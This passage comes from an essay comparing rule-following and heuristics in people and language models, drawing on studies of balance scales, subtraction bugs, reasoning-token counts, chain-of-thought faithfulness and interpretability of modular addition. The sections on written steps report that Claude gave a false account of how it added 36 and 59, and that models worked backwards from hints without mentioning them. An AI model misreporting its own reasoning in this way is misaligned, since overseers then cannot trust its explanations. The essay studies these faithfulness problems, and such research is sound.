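Smith and colleagues found substantial evidence for several rules, including modus ponens, the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans, people drew this inference every time from abstract statements about letters and numbers. They drew modus tollens, the equally valid inference from "if p, then q" and "not q" to "not p", only about three quarters of the time. By the second criterion, modus ponens looks much more like a rule people have than modus tollens does.

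But content can disrupt even modus ponens. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly all concluded that she will study late. When Byrne added that she will study late if the library stays open, only 38 per cent did. The rest may have taken the extra sentence to mean that the original one has an exception, in which case they applied the rule correctly to different premises. This explanation is less plausible for mathematical statements, which have no exceptions, but *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that examples influence reasoning there too.

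### Rivals that show the same signs

Hahn and Chater reviewed many such lines of evidence and found most less conclusive than psychologists had assumed. They usually object that a person who compares new cases with remembered ones would show the same effect, provided the memories are abstract enough.

In a priming experiment, Langston and his colleagues found that people did better on a logic puzzle about permission if the previous puzzle was also about permission, even when its wording was quite different. This shows that people represent something abstract, but not whether it is a rule. They might have a rule for permissions, or they might store individual sentences with the label "permission" and use the label to retrieve a useful example.

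The number of rules a problem needs depends on which rules the theorist assumes, so a link between that number and difficulty can support only one particular theory. Think-aloud reports are useful only if they agree with other measures of what people are doing. Networks that store no rule and compare no examples can make errors like "goed".

Extrapolation is a better test. Suppose people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape, and then see a shape larger than any before. If they copied their response to the most similar shape they remember, they would press for no longer than they ever had. People do press for longer, which Hahn and Chater call strong evidence against similarity. They add that this doesn't establish a rule, because a network with one input and one output could do the same by multiplying the size by a weight. Such a network represents no rule, but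 it applies one procedure to every size, so extrapolation is better evidence in the dispute about networks than in Hahn and Chater's dispute about rules and similarity.

Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test is decisive, but that several lines of evidence pointing the same way may be persuasive. How persuasive they are depends on whether one rival theory could explain them all. A theory that posits sufficiently abstract memories can explain priming, good performance on new items and transfer to a new vocabulary, so the three results together are little more evidence against it than one of them alone. Extrapolation is harder to explain with that theory, so adding it strengthens the case much more.

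### Mistakes on a balance scale

An older method identifies a person's procedure from their mistakes. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a balance with weights hung at different distances from the centre, and asked which side would go down. He proposed that children use one of four rules. Some look only at the weights. Others also look at the distances, but only when the weights are equal. A third group always considers both, but guesses when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. The last group uses the correct rule, which is to multiply weight by distance.

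Siegler chose problems on which the rules give different answers:

| Left side | Right side | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Both, guess if they conflict | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |
| 4 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left |

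On problems like the one in the bottom row, a child who moves from looking only at weight to considering both weight and distance should go from always being right to being right about a third of the time. Siegler found that older children did do worse on such problems. A theory that children simply get better at judging balances would not predict that.

Neural networks can produce this pattern without stored rules. In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland trained a small network on balance problems, with extra examples in which the distances were equal. When scored by Siegler's method, the network went through roughly the same stages as children, although it never settled on multiplying weight by distance. A later network by Thomas Shultz and his colleagues, which added units as it learned, also reached the last stage. The connection weights in both networks changed gradually, and neither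 network ever replaced one explicit rule with another.

Even the last stage is ambiguous, because someone who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them also gets all three problems in the table right. In the middle row, for instance, adding gives 5 on the left and 6 on the right, and multiplying gives 6 and 8. To tell the two methods apart, a tester needs a problem such as 4 weights at distance 1 against 2 weights at distance 3, where adding predicts balance and multiplying predicts that the right side goes down.

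Children do better on balance-scale problems when the products of weight and distance on the two sides are further apart. This also complicates Siegler's account, because the size of the difference would not affect a child who strictly followed one of his rules. McClelland's network showed the same sensitivity, as one would expect of a system that adds up weighted signals.

### Bugs in subtraction

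John Seely Brown and Richard Burton applied the same idea to school arithmetic in 1978. They described subtraction as a set of small procedures and attributed many of children's wrong answers to a fault in one of these procedures, which they called a bug. Their computer program searched for the bug, or combination of bugs, that best reproduced all of a child's answers, right and wrong.

Different wrong answers to the same subtraction problem can reveal different faults. The correct answer to 62 − 38 is 24. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child with this bug works out 8 − 2 = 6 and 6 − 3 = 3, and answers 36. Another child borrows ten for the ones column but forgets to take it from the tens. She works out 12 − 8 = 4 and 6 − 3 = 3, and answers 34.

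Whether the two children's answers differ also depends on the problem. On 85 − 32 neither child needs to borrow, so both are right. On 62 − 37 both answer 35, because 7 − 2 and 12 − 7 are both 5. This happens whenever the lower digit is 5 more than the upper one, as it is in one in nine of the digit pairs that require borrowing.

A diagnosis becomes convincing when it predicts wrong answers to new problems. A child who slipped at random, with all nine wrong digits equally likely, would have about a 1 in 6,600 chance of writing the digit that the bug predicts on four problems in a row. Such consistency is also evidence for a general but faulty procedure, because there is no obvious reason for unrelated shortcuts to fail in the same way in every column.

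Children often don't make the same systematic error, or bug, each time. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later proposed that a child who reaches a step she can't carry out improvises a repair, and VanLehn found that many children showed different bugs on tests only days apart. A tester who expects a single stable bug would attribute much of this variation to carelessness. A tester could make the same mistake with a language model that has a sound procedure for most of a sum but several ways of getting past the hard step.

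A network's graded outputs can distinguish even between algorithms that always give the same top answer. They do so for two algorithms that small networks use to add numbers represented as points on a circle.

### Effort that rises and falls together

*What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists errors among four kinds of evidence for a theory of how the mind breaks a task into simpler operations. Another, which Pylyshyn emphasised, is relative complexity. If two systems run the same algorithm, the problems that take one more steps should take the other more steps too. A child might need two seconds to add each column of a sum and a computer two billionths of a second, but if both use column addition, both should take about ten times as long to add 20 columns as to add two.

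A mismatch in processing times is strong evidence that two systems use different algorithms, as long as each kind of step takes a roughly constant time. A match is weaker evidence that they share one, because a system that used the 54,000 cues one column at a time would also take ten times as long over 20 columns as over two. To distinguish that system from one doing column addition, a tester would have to keep the length fixed and vary the number of carries, which add work to column addition but not to looking up a cue.

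A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so the closest thing it has to a response time is the number of tokens it writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing first, and these models write many more tokens before answering some problems than others.

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how many tokens a model used to reason through problems with how long people took on the same problems. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the study used DeepSeek-R1 and seven tasks. Within tasks, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in human times. The correlation between the seven tasks' average token counts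 and average human times was 0.97.

One possible explanation is that longer questions take people longer to read and lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response times. After controlling for length, there was still a clear relationship between human response times and how much models wrote, for models including the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

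Difficulty is a harder confound to remove. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, essentially every model wrote more on harder problems, whichever company built it. If the same problems are hard for people and models, and both work longer on them, their effort will correlate even if their algorithms have nothing in common. Dujmović made a similar objection to the original study. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is at what they call the rational level, close to Marr's computational level, and not at the algorithmic level. On that reading, the study provides no evidence about whether models and people use the same rules.

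### What a token count measures

Token counts seem to reflect how much computation a problem needs. *Think Fast* (2026) found that when models had to answer without reasoning, they tended to fail the problems on which they otherwise used the most reasoning tokens. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation was about −0.7. This makes sense if those problems require more steps than a single pass through the layers allows.

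But some of the tokens contribute little to the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. Inserting a single "wait" into its reasoning made another "wait" about 100 times as likely. Counting tokens as steps would therefore include many that the model produces out of habit.

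Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on a model's reasoning effort. They gave two GPT-OSS models six tasks at low, medium and high effort settings, and found nearly identical correlations with human times at each. They take this as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. However, the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote, and did not change it at all for arithmetic, so the correlations would be expected to stay similar.

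Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, but the three effort settings gave such similar results that these amount to little more than 16 separate tests. A carry reliably slowed people down when the problem was in numerals, but not when it was in words. Only the larger model showed the same difference. A general habit of writing at length seems unlikely to produce that pattern. The pattern still doesn't show that the model uses column addition, since a system that estimates whether a carry is coming might also take longer when there is one.

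Other studies found a weaker match between models and people. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general relationship between the models' token counts and human response times, though o4-mini tended to use more tokens when people took longer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that both people and models slow down on harder problems, but models write more on the problems they get wrong, while people spend less time on theirs. People presumably give up because they lose motivation, which needn't mean they solve problems differently from models.

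A tester can check whether a model follows a rule without comparing it to humans, by working out how many steps a proposed algorithm needs for each problem and seeing whether the token count follows that number. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) comes close to this with a task in which models had to weigh up the letters in a sequence. A procedure that goes through the letters one by one should take longer on longer sequences, but how one-sided the evidence is should make no difference. In all seven models, reasoning grew markedly with the length of the sequence. It also became somewhat shorter when the evidence was more one-sided, which plain counting doesn't predict but less rechecking would explain. Token counts can't show whether the steps a model writes are the ones that produce its answer.

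### Common answers and common tasks

Addition works the same way for every number, so a system that only adds should be as accurate when the answer is a common number as when it is a rare one. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models would not be equally accurate, because they learn by predicting text. They found that GPT-4 counted much better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. In another of their tests, described by Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely series of words.

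A model that follows a rule could still show these effects if it counted with some error and combined the result with a preference for common numbers. Suppose 29 and 30 were the only possible answers. GPT-4's scores of 17 and 97 per cent would then fit a count that favoured the true answer by about 2.6 to 1, together with a preference for "30" of about 12.6 to 1. If the count favoured the true answer by 1,000 to 1, a model with the same preference would be right about 99 per cent of the time even when the answer was 29. The reason to doubt that GPT-4 is counting is therefore the ratio of 2.6 to 1, which is very weak for a count and is what we would expect from a rough estimate of the list's length.

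Varying the difficulty of the task can test whether the effect of frequency comes from noise in applying a rule. If it does, the effect should shrink as the calculation gets easier, for example with shorter lists or with room to number the letters. If the effect stays as large on lists that the model can count without difficulty, imprecise counting can't explain it.

Better performance on common tasks is stronger evidence against rule-following than better performance on common answers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". People have long used a shift of 13 online to hide jokes and spoilers, while a shift of 2 is rare. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better at decoding messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. A preference for likely sentences can't explain this, because the decoded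 messages can be the same in both cases. A procedure with a variable for the size of the shift should handle 2 at least as easily as 13, whereas a list of 26 letter pairs learned from examples with a shift of 13 would work only for that shift.

Familiarity also affects how people apply rules. Brooks and Hannah taught people to classify items and found that familiar-looking features influenced them more than new-looking ones that satisfied the rule equally well, even when they had been told the rule at the start. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) found that practised people use both rules and remembered examples, and do better on examples they have seen repeatedly. Some of these people could have stated the rule, but by the first of Smith and colleagues' criteria they would seem not to have one.

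McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024. Its largest gains over earlier models were on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, as one would expect if it had begun to use a more general procedure. But o1 was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was common. Decoding a message letter by letter takes the same number of steps whether or not the message is a likely sentence, so the difference in tokens suggests that o1 was also guessing ahead from the part it had already decoded.

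## Written steps and stated rules

A language model can write out its working before it answers, or answer first and explain itself when asked. These are different kinds of evidence about how it got the answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering 36 + 59, the network uses those words as input when it computes every later token, so they may be part of how it gets 95. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected the answer, and may be a false report of how the model got it.

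*State over Tokens* (2025) describes written steps as external storage for a computation. The network could recompute all its activations from the text so far, so the text holds everything that has to pass from one token to the next. But the words may not play the role in the computation that their meaning suggests to a reader.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known false report comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it adds two-digit numbers. A single unit in a network tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the first. It had 30 million "features", each rarely active and often responding to something a person can name. To see what the arithmetic features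 responded to, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. In the path for rough size, features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths together determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This is nearly the system with 500 cues described earlier, and nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1.

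The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights.

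On this account, the model would give the textbook explanation whatever method it used, so the explanation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A tester who saw only the correct answer and explanation might easily have mistaken them for two pieces of evidence that the model used column addition.

The internal evidence also calls for caution. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable network is an imperfect copy, so it could have missed something. The last-digit path is also less narrow than its name suggests, because the model uses the same arithmetic in very different texts. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9,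 the model predicted 1998. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that digit-by-digit circuits in other models amount to more than heuristics.

Models can sometimes report on themselves accurately. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied models that had learned through extra training to give particular weights to the attributes of the options in a decision. The models could state those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports, including reports about other decisions. These reports describe the model at Peacocke's level 1.5, not at the algorithmic level.

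### The same dispute about people

People can also misreport why they made a choice. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. They talked about the stockings instead, much as Claude talked about carrying.

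Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people who think aloud can report what they are attending to at that moment, but people asked afterwards why they did something may have to work out a plausible answer. On this view, a person who mutters "fifteen, carry one" while adding gives good evidence that she is using column addition, but she can't tell us how she retrieved 15 as the sum of 6 and 9.

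Claude's explanation was of the less reliable kind, since Claude gave it afterwards, in answer to a question. Text that a model writes before answering is more like thinking aloud, but it is closer still to doing sums on paper, because the model gets no further passes through its layers once it stops writing, while a person who stops talking can usually go on thinking.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 170,000 pieces of model reasoning with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People more often worked with abstract ideas, nested one part of a problem inside another and monitored their own progress, while models mostly moved forward one step at a time. This difference between the texts would also be a difference between mechanisms only if the texts were related to the underlying thinking in the same way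 for people and models.

### Stated rules on ConceptARC

Asking for the rule along with the answer can still reveal things that the answer alone doesn't show. In ConceptARC puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 of these puzzles and asked for both the transformed grid and the rule. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them.

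In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer, but its rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number.

The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and could run Python. People saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that didn't fit | Unclassified |
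|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. About a fifth of o3's and Gemini's correct answers therefore came with an unintended rule. The contrast with people is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be 22 per cent, slightly above o3's. People who saw pictures also had no code numbers that could mislead them.

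In more than 90 per cent of cases, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was right. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. But the two would match just as well if a model had worked out the grid first and then written a rule to describe it, so the match does not show that the models used the rules they stated.

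An unintended rule can also be a general procedure rather than a heuristic. "Return the second-smallest of the rarest colours", for example, has variables and applies to any grid. A model that uses it has generalised from the examples in an unexpected way, much as Kripke's sceptic imagines someone learning quus. Other rules were closer to heuristics, such as lists with a separate case for each example. The kind of rule also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the problems three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of the problems.

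*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a successor study, tested five models, including the newer GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote the rule for each of 400 similar puzzles as a Python program. In separate conversations, they also judged whether examples followed the rule, invented an example, repaired a faulty one and worked backwards from an output. The three named models got 84 to 89 per cent of ordinary test grids right, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles.

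The researchers conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The errors themselves are more informative, because the models made them on puzzles whose rule they could write down. But each test took place in a new conversation, so a model may have inferred a different rule the second time rather than ignored the one it had. The study didn't sort the programs into intended and unintended rules, so we can't tell whether the newer models rely on unintended ones less.

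One correct grid is weak evidence that a model is following a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave recent open models ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual few. The best model got 63 per cent of grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

### Altering, cutting and swapping steps

Researchers test whether written reasoning causes an answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates two questions: whether the conclusion of the reasoning depends on its earlier steps, and whether the final answer depends on the reasoning.

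*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports tests on four Qwen3 models, which answered questions about paragraphs in the prompt. Replacing the correct answer throughout the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40 to 58 per cent of the previously correct final answers wrong, while deleting a step made only 5 to 11 per cent wrong. The models often took their final answer from the conclusion stated in the reasoning, but that doesn't show that the steps led to the conclusion.

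In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether a model uses the individual steps it writes down. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts, such as "the guide of Blick is Tarn" and "the friend of Tarn is Osk", and asked who the friend of Blick's guide was. The model had to write down each link. In an interchange intervention, they then inserted activations from a run in which the model had written another name at the point where it wrote "Tarn". If the model used that step, its answer should change to the other person's friend, not just to any wrong name. It did so in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they inserted the same activations at a random point.

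Editing the name in the text redirected 88.2 per cent of answers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how far the model relies on its steps. But part of the gap may come from their own method, because altering the activations for the original fact in the prompt redirected only 83 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps much less as the chains got longer, with the share of redirected answers falling from 68 per cent for two links to 30 per cent for six.

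On some tasks the written steps matter much less. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct solution and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on a general knowledge test and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning problems. They also found that DeepSeek's extra training in reasoning made a small model less likely to carry an error into its answer.

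A model may be using its written steps even if an error in them doesn't change its answer. The question is still in the prompt, so the model could correct a miscopied number and continue with the same method, as a careful reader would. Jia and Mu tried to separate cases where the model corrected the error from cases where it ignored it, but the proportions changed greatly with the instructions they gave the model that sorted the cases.

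Researchers can also test written reasoning without planting errors in it, by cutting it short. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On easier questions, which mostly needed recall, the models could often give their final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and rose as the reasoning went on. The researchers could also save tokens by stopping the models once a probe of their activations predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80 per cent of tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, at similar accuracy.

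Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at cases where reasoning helped, and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, Gemma 4 reached that sentence 13 to 23 per cent of the way through its reasoning, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b 43 to 68 per cent. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for numbers after it. The comparison is a little unfair, because when the later numbers were changed, the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning. Much of the later text also consists of checking, which can be useful even when it finds no mistake and so leaves the answer unchanged.

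Models can learn to answer correctly without writing valid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic word problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. The solutions these models wrote were never valid, yet they answered 82 per cent of problems correctly within the range of their training. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20 per cent of those with fifteen. In the recursive addition test, most of Qwen3-32B's correct sums also came without correct steps.

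The steps a model writes before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude's written working for the square root of 0.64 matched an intermediate step inside the network. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

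### One pass or the whole text

Suppose a model writes out column addition for 36 + 59, and each written step affects the next. To write "6 + 9 = 15", the network might use a last-digit feature and a rough estimate of size, as Claude did for the whole sum. Each pass through the layers would then be heuristic, even though the written steps together followed the school method. Similarly, a child who adds by columns relies on a hundred memorised sums, and we still say she is adding.

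Whether a model follows a rule depends on which system we mean. The mechanism may be heuristic within a single pass of the network and still be rule-based in the larger system that includes the text the network writes and reads back.

The choice is more than a matter of wording, because the larger system must meet two conditions to count as following a rule. The written steps must cause the answer, which rules out the recall questions that models could answer almost from the start. The model must also apply the same procedure at every column, and heuristics inside the steps can undermine this. Scattered errors would suggest a performance limit, while an error that always came with the same pair of digits would suggest a faulty rule, like a child's subtraction bug.

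The choice of system also affects which intermediate states a behavioural test can examine. Within a single pass, these states are activations, which a tester can read or change only with access to the network's internals. In the whole written process, many of them are text, so a tester can study them using only inputs and outputs. For example, a tester who can edit the text and let the model continue can change a carried 1 to a 0 and check whether the next digit falls by one.

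## Reverse-engineered networks for modular addition

Researchers who look for algorithms in a network's weights and activations have had the most success with modular addition, which has few enough possible inputs to test them all.

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. The inputs then run from 0 to 58, which makes only 3,481 pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. If it gets every pair right, we know which function it computes but not which algorithm it uses.

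### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The networks soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, they began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed jump called grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced these answers, so the networks had learned something more general.

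The researchers concluded that the networks add by turning around a circle, much like the circle with 200 marks described earlier, except that they use several circles at once. This method, which others later named the Clock, has four steps for inputs a and b:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers sit side by side. With k = 14, each number sits 14 places further round than the one before.
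2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest.
4. Do the same at a few other frequencies and add up the scores to get the logits.

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next number, 1 against 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

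### Evidence for the Clock

The weights that encode the input numbers had a noticeable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of the five Clock scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also found that, for 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

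They then ran ablations, which remove part of a computation to see what gets worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the network's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. In the middle layer, keeping only ten directions of activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten and keeping the rest made the network do worse than guessing.

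These results are strong evidence that the network relies on a few circles, but weaker evidence about step 2, because a network that combined the points on its circles in some other way would also depend on a few frequencies.

The researchers used their account to define two progress measures, which they tracked through training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more on the circles and less on memory. Performance on unseen pairs stayed flat during this period and improved only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost what it had memorised.

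Both measures come from the logits for all the pairs, so they count as behavioural tests. The logits also show which frequencies matter, because they contain sizeable waves at only those five. Someone who knew to look for waves could therefore have seen the new mechanism forming, without access to the weights, thousands of passes before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

### The Pizza

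In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in another way. They compared two networks that both added every pair of numbers correctly modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. The other had constant attention, so it could not adjust how much it drew on each input.

This restriction matters because the Clock has to multiply coordinates. Attention can multiply, but the units of the middle layer can't directly. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can produce an absolute value, which is all that the method Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza needs.

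The Pizza algorithm starts with the same points on a circle but takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. If w = 2π/59, each number is 6.1 degrees further round than the one before. For 10 + 10, both points are at 61 degrees, and so is their midpoint. For 0 + 20, the points are at 0 and 122 degrees, and the midpoint is again in the direction of 61 degrees, but only 0.48 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 61 degrees gives 122 degrees, the position of 20, which is the right answer to both sums.

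The doubling also works for sums above 59. For 25 + 54 = 79, which is 20 modulo 59, the midpoint lies at 241 degrees, opposite 61 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 122 degrees, since 482 is one full turn plus 122. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, within two opposite slices of the pizza. The network can approximately double an angle t with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

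The midpoint's distance from the centre affects the Pizza's scores. The Clock gives answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), while the Pizza gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For three input pairs whose answer is 20, the table shows how this factor changes the gap between the score for 20 and the score for a wrong answer, 35.

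| Inputs | Extra factor | Gap under the Clock | Gap under the Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 25 and 54 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

Both methods rank 20 first for every pair, so no test of accuracy can tell them apart, but a test of probabilities can. If a network multiplied these scores by ten to get its logits, the Clock would give 20 odds of about 29,000 to 1 over 35 for both 10 + 10 and 0 + 20. The Pizza would give the same odds for 10 + 10, but only about 145 to 1 for 0 + 20.

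The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. When two inputs lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where a little noise can change the answer. Using several circles helps, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network's main circles had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, and the factors for the inputs 25 and 54 on those circles are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its failures depended on the difference between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right.

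### Sorting networks by their outputs

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares a logit's responses to small changes in the code for a and in the code for b. The Pizza treats the two codes alike, so the responses should match. The Clock multiplies the codes, so the responses usually differ. The constant-attention network scored 99 per cent and the standard one 33 per cent. This measure requires access to the network's internals.

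The other measure, distance irrelevance, can be computed from logits alone. It is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same a − b, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that a − b completely determines the logit, as in a perfect Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

In a perfect Clock, the right answer has the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are 0 and the measure is undefined. A value near 1 therefore shows that the variation in this logit in a real network does not depend on distance, but it does not show that the network multiplies coordinates.

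Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by this pattern in the outputs, not by the circuit that produces it, and they treat distance irrelevance as decisive when the two measures conflict. Their classification is therefore partly behavioural. They also first noticed a mechanism other than the Clock partly by looking at the logits. Graded outputs can help to distinguish mechanisms with identical accuracy, once someone has worked out what outputs each mechanism should produce.

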